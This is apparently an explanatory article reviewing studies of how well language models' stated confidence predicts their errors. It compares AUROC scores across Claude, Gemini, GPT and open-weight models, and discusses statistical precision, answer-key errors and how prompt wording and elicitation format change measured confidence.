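The table lists the closed models, using figures from the study's second version, which corrects a parsing error in the first. The error counts are sums of Cacioli's counts for the six subject groups. A few runs stopped early, so some models answered fewer than 1,500 questions.

| | Errors | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74 | 95.1% | 0.806 |
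| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79 | 94.7% | 0.798 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 94.6% | 0.795 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80 | 94.7% | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93.5% | 0.777 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 93.6% | 0.773 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 126 | 91.6% | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 | 94.9% | 0.765 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 95.1% | 0.731 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 127 | 90.7% | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 93.7% | 0.712 |
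| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 94.3% | 0.708 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 134 | 90.2% | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 245 | 81.9% | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 89.5% | 0.649 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 270 | 82.0% | 0.639 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 201 | 86.6% | 0.623 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 520 | 65.3% | 0.582 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest score of all 33 models. Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model from Google, has the lowest, 0.498, which means its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

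Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right, and its confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers. A reviewer who checks the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence would then find about 43% of the errors at an AUROC of 0.806 and about 22% at 0.649, compared with about 10% if the answers were chosen at random. These percentages are only a guide, because real confidence figures cluster on a few round numbers, but even the best score here would leave more than half the errors among the unchecked answers.

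Anthropic's eight models average 0.777 (range 0.708 to 0.806), Google's seven Gemini models average 0.693 (0.623 to 0.765), and OpenAI's five models average 0.695 (0.582 to 0.800). The OpenAI average includes two open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which scored 0.793 and 0.800. The three closed GPT models average 0.627.

GPT-5.4's low score depends heavily on the kind of question. In applied and professional subjects its AUROC was 0.818, not far below Opus 4.6 at 0.847. In formal reasoning it was 0.539, and GPT-5.4 got 41 of those 250 questions wrong, compared with eight for Opus 4.6. The template didn't ask for reasoning, which may have hurt some models more than others on such questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy and AUROC might both be higher in a product that lets it work through a problem first.

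### Differences between subjects

Averaged over all 33 models, AUROC was highest in the applied group (0.750), which includes law, medicine and accounting. It was lowest in formal reasoning (0.655) and natural science (0.662), and between 0.688 and 0.703 in factual recall, social and moral subjects, and the humanities.

Cacioli resampled the questions within each group 500 times to test whether the order of the groups depended on which questions were drawn. The applied group ranked first every time, and formal reasoning and science each ranked in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the applied group was reliably ahead of every other group except factual recall, and no other pair differed reliably.

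Cacioli suggests that a model may have a clearer internal trace of whether it knows a legal or medical fact, whereas every step of a faulty derivation can look plausible. The study does not test this idea.

The differences might also reflect how good the models are at each kind of task, because a model that is better at a task has more information to base its confidence on. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) shows this problem in GPT-5, Mistral Medium and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each combination of model and task had 10,000 to 20,000 trials, and the rank correlation between AUROC and task performance was 0.9.

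The M-ratio, which adjusts for task performance, was between about 0.65 and 0.90, below the ideal value of 1 for every model. GPT-5's AUROC varied considerably from task to task, but its M-ratio did not differ reliably. DeepSeek's AUROC on the positive-or-negative task was higher than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task, but its M-ratio was lower.

On MMLU, the applied group has the highest average AUROC but the lowest average accuracy, at 82.8%, while the humanities have the highest accuracy, at 92.2%. Harder subjects therefore do not always have lower AUROC. However, the applied group could contain questions with a wider range of difficulty, which by itself would raise AUROC.

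Cacioli also found that two subjects in the same group were no more alike in how AUROC varied across models than two subjects from different groups. The average of 0.750 for applied subjects is therefore a poor forecast of the AUROC for accounting or law alone.

### Which results repeat

Cacioli also split the questions randomly into halves and calculated each model's AUROC on both. Models that did well on one half usually did well on the other, with a correlation of 0.868 across the 33 models. The correlation is this high partly because the models' scores differ so much. Four Gemma 3 models scored between 0.498 and 0.565, and even a small test would put them below Claude. The correlation is much weaker evidence about the order of the seven Claude models that scored between 0.767 and 0.806.

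A single model's pattern of scores across subjects hardly repeats from one set of questions to another. Cacioli compared each model's six subject scores on one half of the questions with its six scores on the other half and found a median correlation of about 0.16. The standard adjustment for halving the number of questions raises this only to 0.27. If a model's weakest score is in natural science, there is little reason to expect the same on another 1,500 MMLU questions.

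Scores can also change when the questions stay the same, even at a temperature of 0. Cacioli reran GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, after three months with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 questions included in both runs, GLM-5 made 35 errors the first time and 38 the second, and 98.5% of its answers were graded the same way. But the AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759 because the confidence figures for individual questions had changed; their correlation between runs was only 0.71.

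These scores also apply to only one way of asking about confidence. In a separate test, 20 of the models chose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Their results on that test did not predict their AUROC on MMLU.

### Better doubt or fewer errors

AUROC rose from 0.708 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5, and from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer models may score higher because they assign lower confidence to the errors they still make, or because they no longer make many of the confident errors that lowered the older models' scores.

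To tell these apart, Cacioli took the questions the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence and checked how the newer model answered them. "Fixed" is the share the newer model answered correctly. The last column gives the average change in confidence, in points, on questions both models got wrong.

| | Questions | Fixed | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
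| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 to V3.2 (open-weight) | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to R1 (open-weight) | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

Gemma 3 27B stated at least 70% confidence on practically every question it got wrong. Gemma 4 fixed most of those errors, but its confidence in the remaining ones hardly fell. Its confidence averaged 97.2% on the questions it fixed and 90.8% on those that Gemma 4 got wrong but Gemma 3 got right. The difference raises AUROC however narrow it is, but a customer who wants to use it has to set a review threshold somewhere between 91% and 97%.

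Opus 4.5 fixed only about a third of the older model's confident errors. On those it still got wrong, average confidence fell from 89.1% to 81.2%, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring. Part of this fall could be a selection effect, since errors chosen for their high confidence will tend to show lower confidence when measured again. But the comparison between Opus 4.5 and 4.7 uses the same selection and shows no fall, so the effect is probably small.

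Opus 4.5's confidence fell from 85.7% to 77.9% on the questions it newly got right, almost exactly as much as on those it still got wrong. The fall therefore didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones among these questions. The rise in AUROC over the whole test must come largely from lower confidence on hard questions relative to easy ones. It doesn't show that the model's confidence can identify which answers to hard questions are wrong.

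### Why accurate models are hard to rank

A test with few errors gives an imprecise AUROC, however many questions it has. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation for the standard error in 1982. If A is the AUROC, n₁ the number of answers in the class treated as positive, and n₂ the number in the other class, then

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). Q₁ estimates the chance that two random positives both rank above one random negative, and Q₂ the chance that one random positive ranks above two random negatives. These short expressions assume a particular shape for the scores, in which the positive class is more spread out. The result therefore depends on whether right or wrong answers count as positive.

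A typical subject group for an accurate model has 230 right answers and 20 wrong ones. With an AUROC of 0.75, Q₁ is 0.600, Q₂ is 0.643 and A² is 0.5625. If right answers are the positive class, the sum in the square brackets is 10.3, and dividing it by 4,600 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.047. If wrong answers are the positive class, the sum is 19.3 and the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.065.

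When two models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times that of a single model. The difference must then be about 1.96 × √2 times the single standard error, or roughly 0.13 to 0.18, to be significant at the 5% level. Most differences between providers within one subject are smaller.

Cacioli's intervals, which come from resampling the actual answers, are consistent with this. The 33 models have six subject scores each, or 198 in all. The median number of errors per score is 20, and 28 scores have fewer than ten. The median 95% interval is 0.202 wide, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.05.

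Pooling all six subject groups makes the estimates more precise, but not precise enough to rank the top models. With Opus 4.6's 74 errors, the formula gives a standard error of 0.020 to 0.031, so two independently tested models with similar standard errors would have to differ by about 0.055 to 0.086 for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. The top seven Claude models are all within 0.039 of one another. The gap of 0.157 between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 is large enough to be convincing, at least for this test and template.

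Adding questions that the model gets right does little to reduce the uncertainty. *Resolving power* (2023) applies the same formula and shows that the standard error falls sharply as the rarer class becomes more common. To detect a difference of 0.05 between two models that are both right 95% of the time, a researcher would need about 130 to 250 errors from each, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 questions. Even then, a true difference of 0.05 would reach significance only about half the time.

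Asking both models the same questions narrows the margin, because some of the luck in which questions are drawn then affects both scores equally. For example, a question built on a popular misconception may produce a confident error from both models and lower both scores. If the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed with 20 errors falls from 0.13–0.18 to about 0.09–0.13. The benefit is larger when the models make the same mistakes. Opus 4.1 made 86 errors and Opus 4.7 made 80, and both got the same 49 questions wrong. Models from different providers may share fewer mistakes, in which case using the same questions will help less.

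#### When there are almost no errors

When a model makes very few errors, even the reported interval can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro made only seven errors in natural science, yet its AUROC of 0.485 had an interval of just 0.470 to 0.497. The interval is most likely so narrow because all seven errors had the same top confidence figure, as did about 159 of the 164 right answers. This would produce an AUROC of 0.485 and almost exactly the reported interval.

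Resampling seven errors with identical confidence can only produce more of the same, so the interval leaves out the main uncertainty, which is how confident the model would be in its next error. Even if 35% of its science errors had low confidence, a sample of seven would include none of them 5% of the time. The true AUROC could then be about 0.66. Seven errors are therefore too few to establish Cacioli's claim that the model's confidence in science is at chance.

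The newest models can be harder to test because they make fewer errors. In an exploratory comparison on 108 medical trials, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 has no AUROC because it made no errors, so there were no wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested GPT-6 Sol on 172 questions from Spanish medical exams in October 2026. At medium reasoning effort, it got one wrong. All 170 answers with at least 90% confidence were right, so at most one right answer had confidence as low as the error's, and the AUROC is at least 0.994. This score depends on one answer, and the answer key for that question is more than a decade old and may be out of date. If it is, the model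 made no errors and its AUROC is undefined. On 52 harder diagnostic cases, the model made 12 errors and had an AUROC of 0.872, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07.

Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the recorded errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) calculates this effect by splitting the recorded right and wrong answers according to whether their labels are correct. Suppose the key were wrong on 30 of 1,500 questions, and a model answered those 30 correctly but made 44 real errors. It would have 74 recorded errors, as many as Opus 4.6. If its confidence separated real errors perfectly, but was no lower on the 30 mislabelled answers than on other right answers, its measured AUROC would be about 0.80. The figure of 30 is invented, but the example shows that scores near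 0.8 on an old public test could reflect the limits of the test as much as those of the model.

### Eighty older models on a harder test

Harder questions produce more errors, which makes the scores more precise. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. GPT-4.1 mini got 76% right. If every reply were usable, that would leave nearly 2,900 errors and give a standard error of about 0.005. The study appeared in May 2025, and its closed models are a generation or more older than most of Cacioli's.

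Tao and colleagues prompted each model to give a short step-by-step explanation, an answer, and a confidence figure from 0 to 100, and to hedge in words where it was unsure. They then compared three signals from each reply: the stated number, an average of the token probabilities over the whole reply, and a score for the wording. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the wording without seeing the stated number. The table gives the AUROC of each signal for some of the closed models. A dash means there were no token probabilities to test.

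| | Accuracy | Stated number | Wording | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42.1% | 0.525 | 0.649 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.3% | 0.676 | 0.718 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.755 | 0.747 | – |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.706 | 0.728 | 0.646 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |
| o1-mini | 71.3% | 0.776 | 0.777 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74.1% | 0.674 | 0.705 | 0.661 |
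| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.721 | 0.744 | 0.707 |
| Grok-3 beta | 77.4% | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 |

Among the closed models, the stated confidence of Grok-3 beta and Grok-3 mini best separated right answers from wrong ones, with scores of 0.790 and 0.791. Most of the calibration studies did not include Grok.

Stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did for 11 of the 13 closed models that supplied both. This is somewhat reassuring for customers who have since lost access to token probabilities. But the token probabilities were averaged over the whole reply, including the explanation, where a low probability may reflect only an unusual choice of words. The probability of the answer letter alone might have done better.

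Tao and colleagues conclude that hedging in words is the best of the three signals, by about 10% on average. The advantage is small or absent for the stronger closed models, as the table shows, and largest for weak models. Tao and colleagues found a reason for this in the smallest models, which often ignored the required format. The judging model scored such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong. A customer of a current closed model should not expect the same benefit. The results also leave out replies from which the researchers' code could not extract an answer or a confidence score, which made up 17% of replies on average.

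The models that appear in both studies score very differently in each. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an AUROC of 0.721 on MMLU-Pro and 0.623 on MMLU, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had 0.720 and 0.639, and the open-weight Gemma 3 27B had 0.718 and 0.565. These differences come from changing the test and template, not the model, and range from 0.081 to 0.153. By comparison, the gap between the Anthropic and Gemini averages in Cacioli's results is 0.084.

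The two studies also disagree about the subjects in which confidence best separates right answers from wrong ones. Tao and colleagues found that AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Cacioli placed law in the best group and ranked mathematics and physics lower.

The written explanation may account for part of both differences, since the models in the 2025 study worked through each problem before stating their confidence, while Cacioli's template puts the answer letter first. Tests of the open-weight Qwen3 models are consistent with this. With reasoning mode on, the AUROC of the stated confidence rose from 0.712 to 0.764 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.704 to 0.750 for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 2025 study and Cacioli's also used different questions, so comparing them can't show how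 much the explanation contributes.

### Family rankings on other tasks

Anthropic's models, which lead on MMLU, also lead on some other tasks but not all. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), small closed models graded students' answers and stated their confidence in each grade. Claude Haiku had an AUROC of 0.857 and GPT Nano 0.757, while Gemini Lite's confidence stayed close to 100% whether or not the grade was accurate.

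*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compares five models on questions about tables. Only a Gemini model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.812. Its average confidence was 88.9%, compared with 95% to 99% for the others, which left more room for its confidence to vary between answers.

*When Words Fall Short* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini scored 0.638 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.584 on a combination of three mathematics tests. Haiku scored 0.767 on MMLU, which is 0.183 higher than its mathematics score. That gap is larger than the difference on MMLU between the average Claude model and the average closed GPT model.

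## Experiments that change the prompt

Each study described so far used its own template, so when two of them disagree, the cause could be the questions, the wording or both. To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher has to change only the wording and keep the model and questions the same. Most experiments that do this use open-weight models, often small ones. They show how wording can affect stated confidence, but the effect on a current closed model may be larger or smaller.

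### Changes in the answer and the parsing

Changing the prompt template can change a model's answers as well as its confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) gave open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters the same questions under five templates. They tested no closed models. On SST-2, a test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, Mistral-7B's accuracy varied by 50 percentage points among four of the templates, and Phi-4-mini's by 8. If a model states 90% confidence throughout while its accuracy drops by 50 points, its confidence gap (stated confidence minus accuracy) grows by 50 points.

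A mismatch between the prompt template and the scoring program can have the same effect. One template asked for reasoning before the answer, but the program read only the first character of each reply, so it graded the "T" of "The" instead of the answer letter. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the average accuracy of five models appeared to fall from 80% to 14%. When Karmakar and Chatterjee searched the same replies for phrases such as "final answer", the measured accuracy was 76%.

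The parser can also fail to find the confidence figure. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for it in a follow-up message, after the model had answered. With a template that lightly paraphrased the original question, their parser found a number in fewer than 1% of Mistral-7B's replies on two of the tests and in fewer than 5% on a third. With three other templates, it found one in 29% to 100% of replies, depending on the test. One template caused most of the failures, but an average over all the templates would show only a moderate parsing problem.

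A researcher then must decide how to handle the missing figures. In the first version of his study, Cacioli used a parser that entered 50 whenever it could not extract a number. This happened on 980 of 1,500 questions for the open-weight GPT-oss-120B, and the model's AUROC was 0.530, close to chance. With the invented values removed, the AUROC on the 518 usable replies was 0.800. Leaving replies out can also bias the results, as it may have done with Michael and colleagues' logic puzzles.

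### Holding the answer fixed

The simplest way to keep the answer from changing is to get it first and then vary only the follow-up request for confidence. Kim and Kang used a stricter method with their five open-weight models, placing a fixed answer in the model's reply and letting the model write only the probability. When the fixed answer was the model's original answer, the model's average stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 on any question set, so the method itself has little effect on stated confidence.

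Another method is to run every template in full and compare confidence only where the answers mean the same thing, as Xia and colleagues did. This excludes questions whose answers change with the wording. Those are probably the harder questions, where a warning would be most useful.

Asking a model for its confidence could change its answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, removed the request from their prompts and found no change in accuracy. Their main study covers 30 open-weight models and no closed ones. The answers may also have changed even though accuracy didn't, because a model could lose as many right answers as it gains.

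Any comparison of prompt templates also needs a second run of the original template, to show how much stated confidence varies when the wording stays the same. The open-weight GLM-5's stated confidence correlated at only 0.71 between two runs of the same prompt. For that model, a correlation of 0.7 between two different templates would therefore be no evidence that the wording mattered.

### Shifts in level and changes in ranking

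A prompt template that makes a model more overconfident may do little harm to a customer who has graded records of its past answers. In the invented example below, a model gives the same four answers under three templates.

| | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First right answer | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| Second right answer | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| First wrong answer | 70% | 90% | 95% |
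| Second wrong answer | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Confidence gap | 0.225 | 0.410 | 0.450 |
| AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Template 2 raises every figure but keeps the order, so the customer can move the review threshold from 75% to 92% and still send the same answers to review. Template 3 raises the average only slightly more, but it gives all four answers the same figure, so no relabelling can separate them. Relabelling also fails if a template moves some wrong answers above right ones. Templates 2 and 3 would look nearly the same in an experiment that reported only mean confidence or ECE.

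*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gives an example of good calibration with little discrimination. The study fixed its main hypotheses in advance and tested five open-weight Qwen2.5 models and no closed ones. On 842 questions, the models' stated confidence, after calibration, had an ECE of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better, scoring 0.064 against 0.032 on the middle term of the Brier score, and so had the better Brier score overall (0.147 against 0.171). The models got only 28% of these questions right, and most of the calibrated confidence values stayed close to that average.

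### Asking about ability or effort

The most informative experiment on closed models changes what the model has to rate. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks and asked for seven ratings from 1 to 10 in the same reply as the answer. The ratings included the model's confidence that the answer was correct, its ability to solve the task, and the effort it had spent. Because all seven ratings refer to the same answer, differences between them can't come from a change in the answer.

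The three closed models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, and one listed as GPT 5.2 mini, although the paper's link for it leads to OpenAI's page for GPT-5.2. The standard tasks come from BIG-Bench, a public collection of tests, and the hard ones come from newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. Bhattacharyya and colleagues reversed the effort scale, so high effort counts as a low chance of success. The table shows the confidence gap and the separation for each kind of rating.

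| | Gap: confidence | Gap: ability | Gap: effort | Separation: confidence | Separation: ability | Separation: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, standard | 0.108 | 0.004 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| GPT, hard | 0.372 | 0.433 | 0.257 | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Claude, standard | −0.025 | −0.084 | −0.169 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.032 |
| Claude, hard | 0.196 | 0.168 | −0.060 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.054 |
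| Gemini, standard | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.018 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Gemini, hard | 0.340 | 0.333 | 0.085 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.052 |

On the standard tasks, asking GPT about its ability instead of its confidence reduces its gap from 0.108 to 0.004. The same change widens Claude's gap from −0.025 to −0.084 and barely changes Gemini's. But on the hard tasks, GPT is more overconfident about its ability (0.433) than about its answer (0.372).

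The gaps also depend on how Bhattacharyya and colleagues turned ratings into probabilities. They rescaled each model's ratings on each question so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If a model's average rating is 9 and its highest is 10, the average becomes 0.89 when its lowest rating is 1, but 0.67 when its lowest is 7. A few unusually low ratings on one question could account for the whole difference of 0.104 between GPT's two gaps. Customers who read "9 out of 10" as 90% would also find a different gap.

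The separation figures are safer because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the ratings. They differ most on the hard tasks, where the effort rating separates GPT's right and wrong answers better than its confidence does (0.070 compared with 0.043). GPT got 38.5% of the hard questions right, so stating that figure every time would give a Brier score of 0.237. Perfect recalibration would lower the score to about 0.194 with the confidence ratings and 0.167 with the effort ratings. Gemini's confidence is nearly useless on these tasks, and effort is better by a wider margin.

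Some of this advantage probably comes from mixing many kinds of task. A rating that is low on proverbs and high on mathematics can separate right answers from wrong ones overall, even if it can't do so within mathematics. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues looked at each field separately, confidence was most often the best rating for both GPT and Claude. Across all 12 models, effort did best on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on tasks that mostly need recall.

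For the closed models, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by an average of 0.101 AUROC on the standard tasks and 0.067 on the hard ones. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the best rating was chosen after the results were known. Confidence is also one of the seven, so the gain could not be negative.

A fairer test is to train a program on graded answers to combine all seven ratings, then apply it to other answers. The best of these programs raised the AUROC of the three closed models by an average of 0.053 on standard tasks and 0.107 on hard ones, compared with confidence alone. Some of this gain may come from learning which tasks a model tends to fail, unless the training and test answers came from different tasks. Averaging the ratings instead lowered the AUROC by more than 0.1.

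#### Longer requests for confidence

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared these ratings with longer confidence prompts, using a smaller set of standard tasks and four models, two of them closed. One prompt asked for a confidence figure after each solution step, and another asked for the four best guesses with a figure for each. On GPT, these two prompts reached AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.89, and the plain ability rating also reached 0.89. On Claude, the ability rating predicted errors best, also at 0.89. Unlike the seven ratings, the longer prompts can change the answer, so better reasoning could account for part of their effect.

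#### Asking before the model answers

In another experiment, the models rated themselves before answering and could decline to answer. Claude got 28.2% of the hard questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it was right on 32.2% of the questions it chose to answer. This rose to 35.2% if it first rated its confidence, 39.4% if it rated the effort needed, and 41.5% if it rated confidence, effort and ability. GPT's accuracy rose from 38.5% to 44.8% when it could decline, and none of the ratings raised it above 45.8%. Gemini hardly ever declined a question it would have got wrong, and its accuracy stayed between 52.4% and 53.2%.

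It is unclear whether rating effort made Claude better at choosing which questions to decline. Bhattacharyya and colleagues score the choices with F1, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong with the share of all its errors that it avoided by declining. Claude's F1 rose from 0.487 with the confidence rating to 0.594 with the effort rating. But a model with 28.2% accuracy would score 0.836 by declining every question, because it would avoid all its errors and 71.8% of the questions it declined would have been errors. Claude's F1 may therefore have risen only because it declined more often.

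### Numbers, words and yes-or-no choices

Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that asking for confidence in words instead of numbers made little difference for the two closed models they tried this on. They reran the smaller set of tasks with a scale of ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely", and converted the phrases to numbers from 1 to 10. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of ratings are identical, was 0.95 for GPT's confidence and 0.94 for Claude's. It was lower for the two open-weight models, at 0.88 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.78 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

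Ghosh and colleagues found little agreement between three ways of eliciting confidence from their much smaller models. They asked each model to give a number from 0 to 100, to pick one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and to choose between answering and passing. The rank correlation was 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and passing, and −0.069 between numbers and passing. They had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.60 would be evidence against treating stated confidence as a stable property of the model.

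The number scale had little room to agree with anything, since 87% of the figures were 90 or higher. But the models' choices also contradicted those figures. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. With a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that acted on a stated confidence of 90% would always answer, for an expected 0.7 points. These models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90%.

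The two experiments differ in their response formats as well as in the size of their models. One study's ten phrases correspond one to one with ten numbers, while the other's three formats ask for quite different kinds of response. The closed models' high agreement is encouraging for anyone choosing between words and numbers, but it doesn't extend to choices with payoffs.

The choice of number scale also seems to matter less than the choice of format. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five open-weight models for confidence as a decimal from 0 to 1 and again as a percentage. On MMLU-Pro, stated confidence on the decimal scale was 60 to 78 points above accuracy. The models remained overconfident on the percentage scale, and for four of the five the results shifted by less than 10 points. These figures describe the overall level of confidence, so the ranking of answers by confidence could still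 have changed.

Kim and Kang cite Dai and Wang (2026) for the finding that stated confidence also changes with the response scale. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Dai's *Rescaling Confidence* (2026) among studies in which a model's ratings cluster at one end of the scale. If most ratings are 9 or 10 out of 10, a finer scale could break some of the ties, provided the model uses the extra values.

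In a small experiment on one closed model, GPT-4.1 nano, voting was more accurate with a finer confidence scale. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question and took a vote. Accuracy was 73.1% when every answer had equal weight, 75.3% when answers were weighted by three verbal levels of confidence, and 78.3% when they were weighted by a score from 0 to 10. Some of the gain may come from stronger weighting, because a score of 10 counted ten times as much as a score of 1, while a "very confident" answer counted only three times as much as an "uncertain" one. The answers also came from separate runs with different prompts, so the request for confidence may have changed the answers themselves.

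#### Keep or withdraw

The keep-or-withdraw comparison changes the format most. Cacioli had asked 20 of the models in his MMLU study 524 other questions. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it, and both choices count toward the scores. At least three of the 20 are closed: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between AUROC on this test and AUROC on MMLU with ratings from 0 to 100 was 0.00.

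When Gemini 3.1 Pro could keep or withdraw its answers, it kept 96% of the wrong ones, so its choices gave almost no warning of errors. But its stated percentages predicted errors on MMLU fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.765. By contrast, the choices of three open-weight Gemma 3 models passed Cacioli's validity check, but their percentages on MMLU were close to chance at predicting errors, with AUROCs from 0.498 to 0.565.

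Part of the mismatch comes from reducing confidence to two values. If a model keeps a share r of its right answers and withdraws a share w of its wrong ones, the AUROC of its choices is

AUROC = (r + w) / 2

Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew only 4% of its wrong answers, so the AUROC of its keep-or-withdraw choices cannot exceed 0.52, even if it kept every right answer. The model might still rank its answers well but withdraw only those in which it has very low confidence. Percentages would preserve that ranking and let a customer choose a different threshold.

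However, reducing confidence to two values can't explain the Gemma results. When Cacioli converted the MMLU percentages to yes or no, with a cutoff of 90%, the Gemma 3 models failed the same validity check that three of them had passed on the other test. The difference must come from either the wording of the choice or the questions, but both changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

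With only 20 models, the measured correlation of 0.00 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.45. Some of the scores are also based on very few errors (Gemini 3.1 Pro made 24 on the keep-or-withdraw test), which makes them noisy and weakens any correlation the test could detect. The result is a good reason not to infer one kind of confidence from the other, but it does not establish that they are unrelated.

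#### Asking for a range

For questions with numerical answers, LifeEval gives the model a range and asks for the probability that the true value lies within it. A researcher can instead fix the probabilities and ask for the values, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for a city's population. If the model is well calibrated, the true value lies between the 10th and 90th percentiles on 80% of the questions.

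The standard penalty for the 90th percentile is 0.9 times the shortfall when the true value is higher than the model's estimate and 0.1 times the excess when it is lower. If the model outputs 300,000 for a city of 400,000, the penalty is 90,000, compared with 10,000 for a city of 200,000. The expected penalty is smallest when the model outputs its true 90th percentile, so this is a proper scoring rule for percentiles, as the Brier score is for probabilities. The format also allows a check without an answer key. If separate requests produce a larger population for a city than for its country, at least one estimate must be wrong.

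### Rewording the instructions

Slightly rewording a task seems to have little effect on the level of stated confidence. Xia and colleagues tested 11 models with ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The only closed models were from the GPT-4o family, and the results below are averages over all 11.

They define three measures, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of a model's confidence across prompts that led to the same answer. Stability is the same calculation for repeated samples with one prompt, using the largest group of answers that mean the same thing. Sensitivity measures how far confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. To calculate it, they take the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups of answers, subtract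 the average difference within the largest group, and take the absolute value.

For example, suppose a researcher asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. The model outputs 1932 eight times, always with 90% confidence, and 1934 twice, both times with 85%. Its stability on this question is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.05.

| Stated confidence, average of 11 models | SciQ (science trivia) | PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) |
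|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Stability | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| AUROC | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| ECE | 0.15 | 0.61 |

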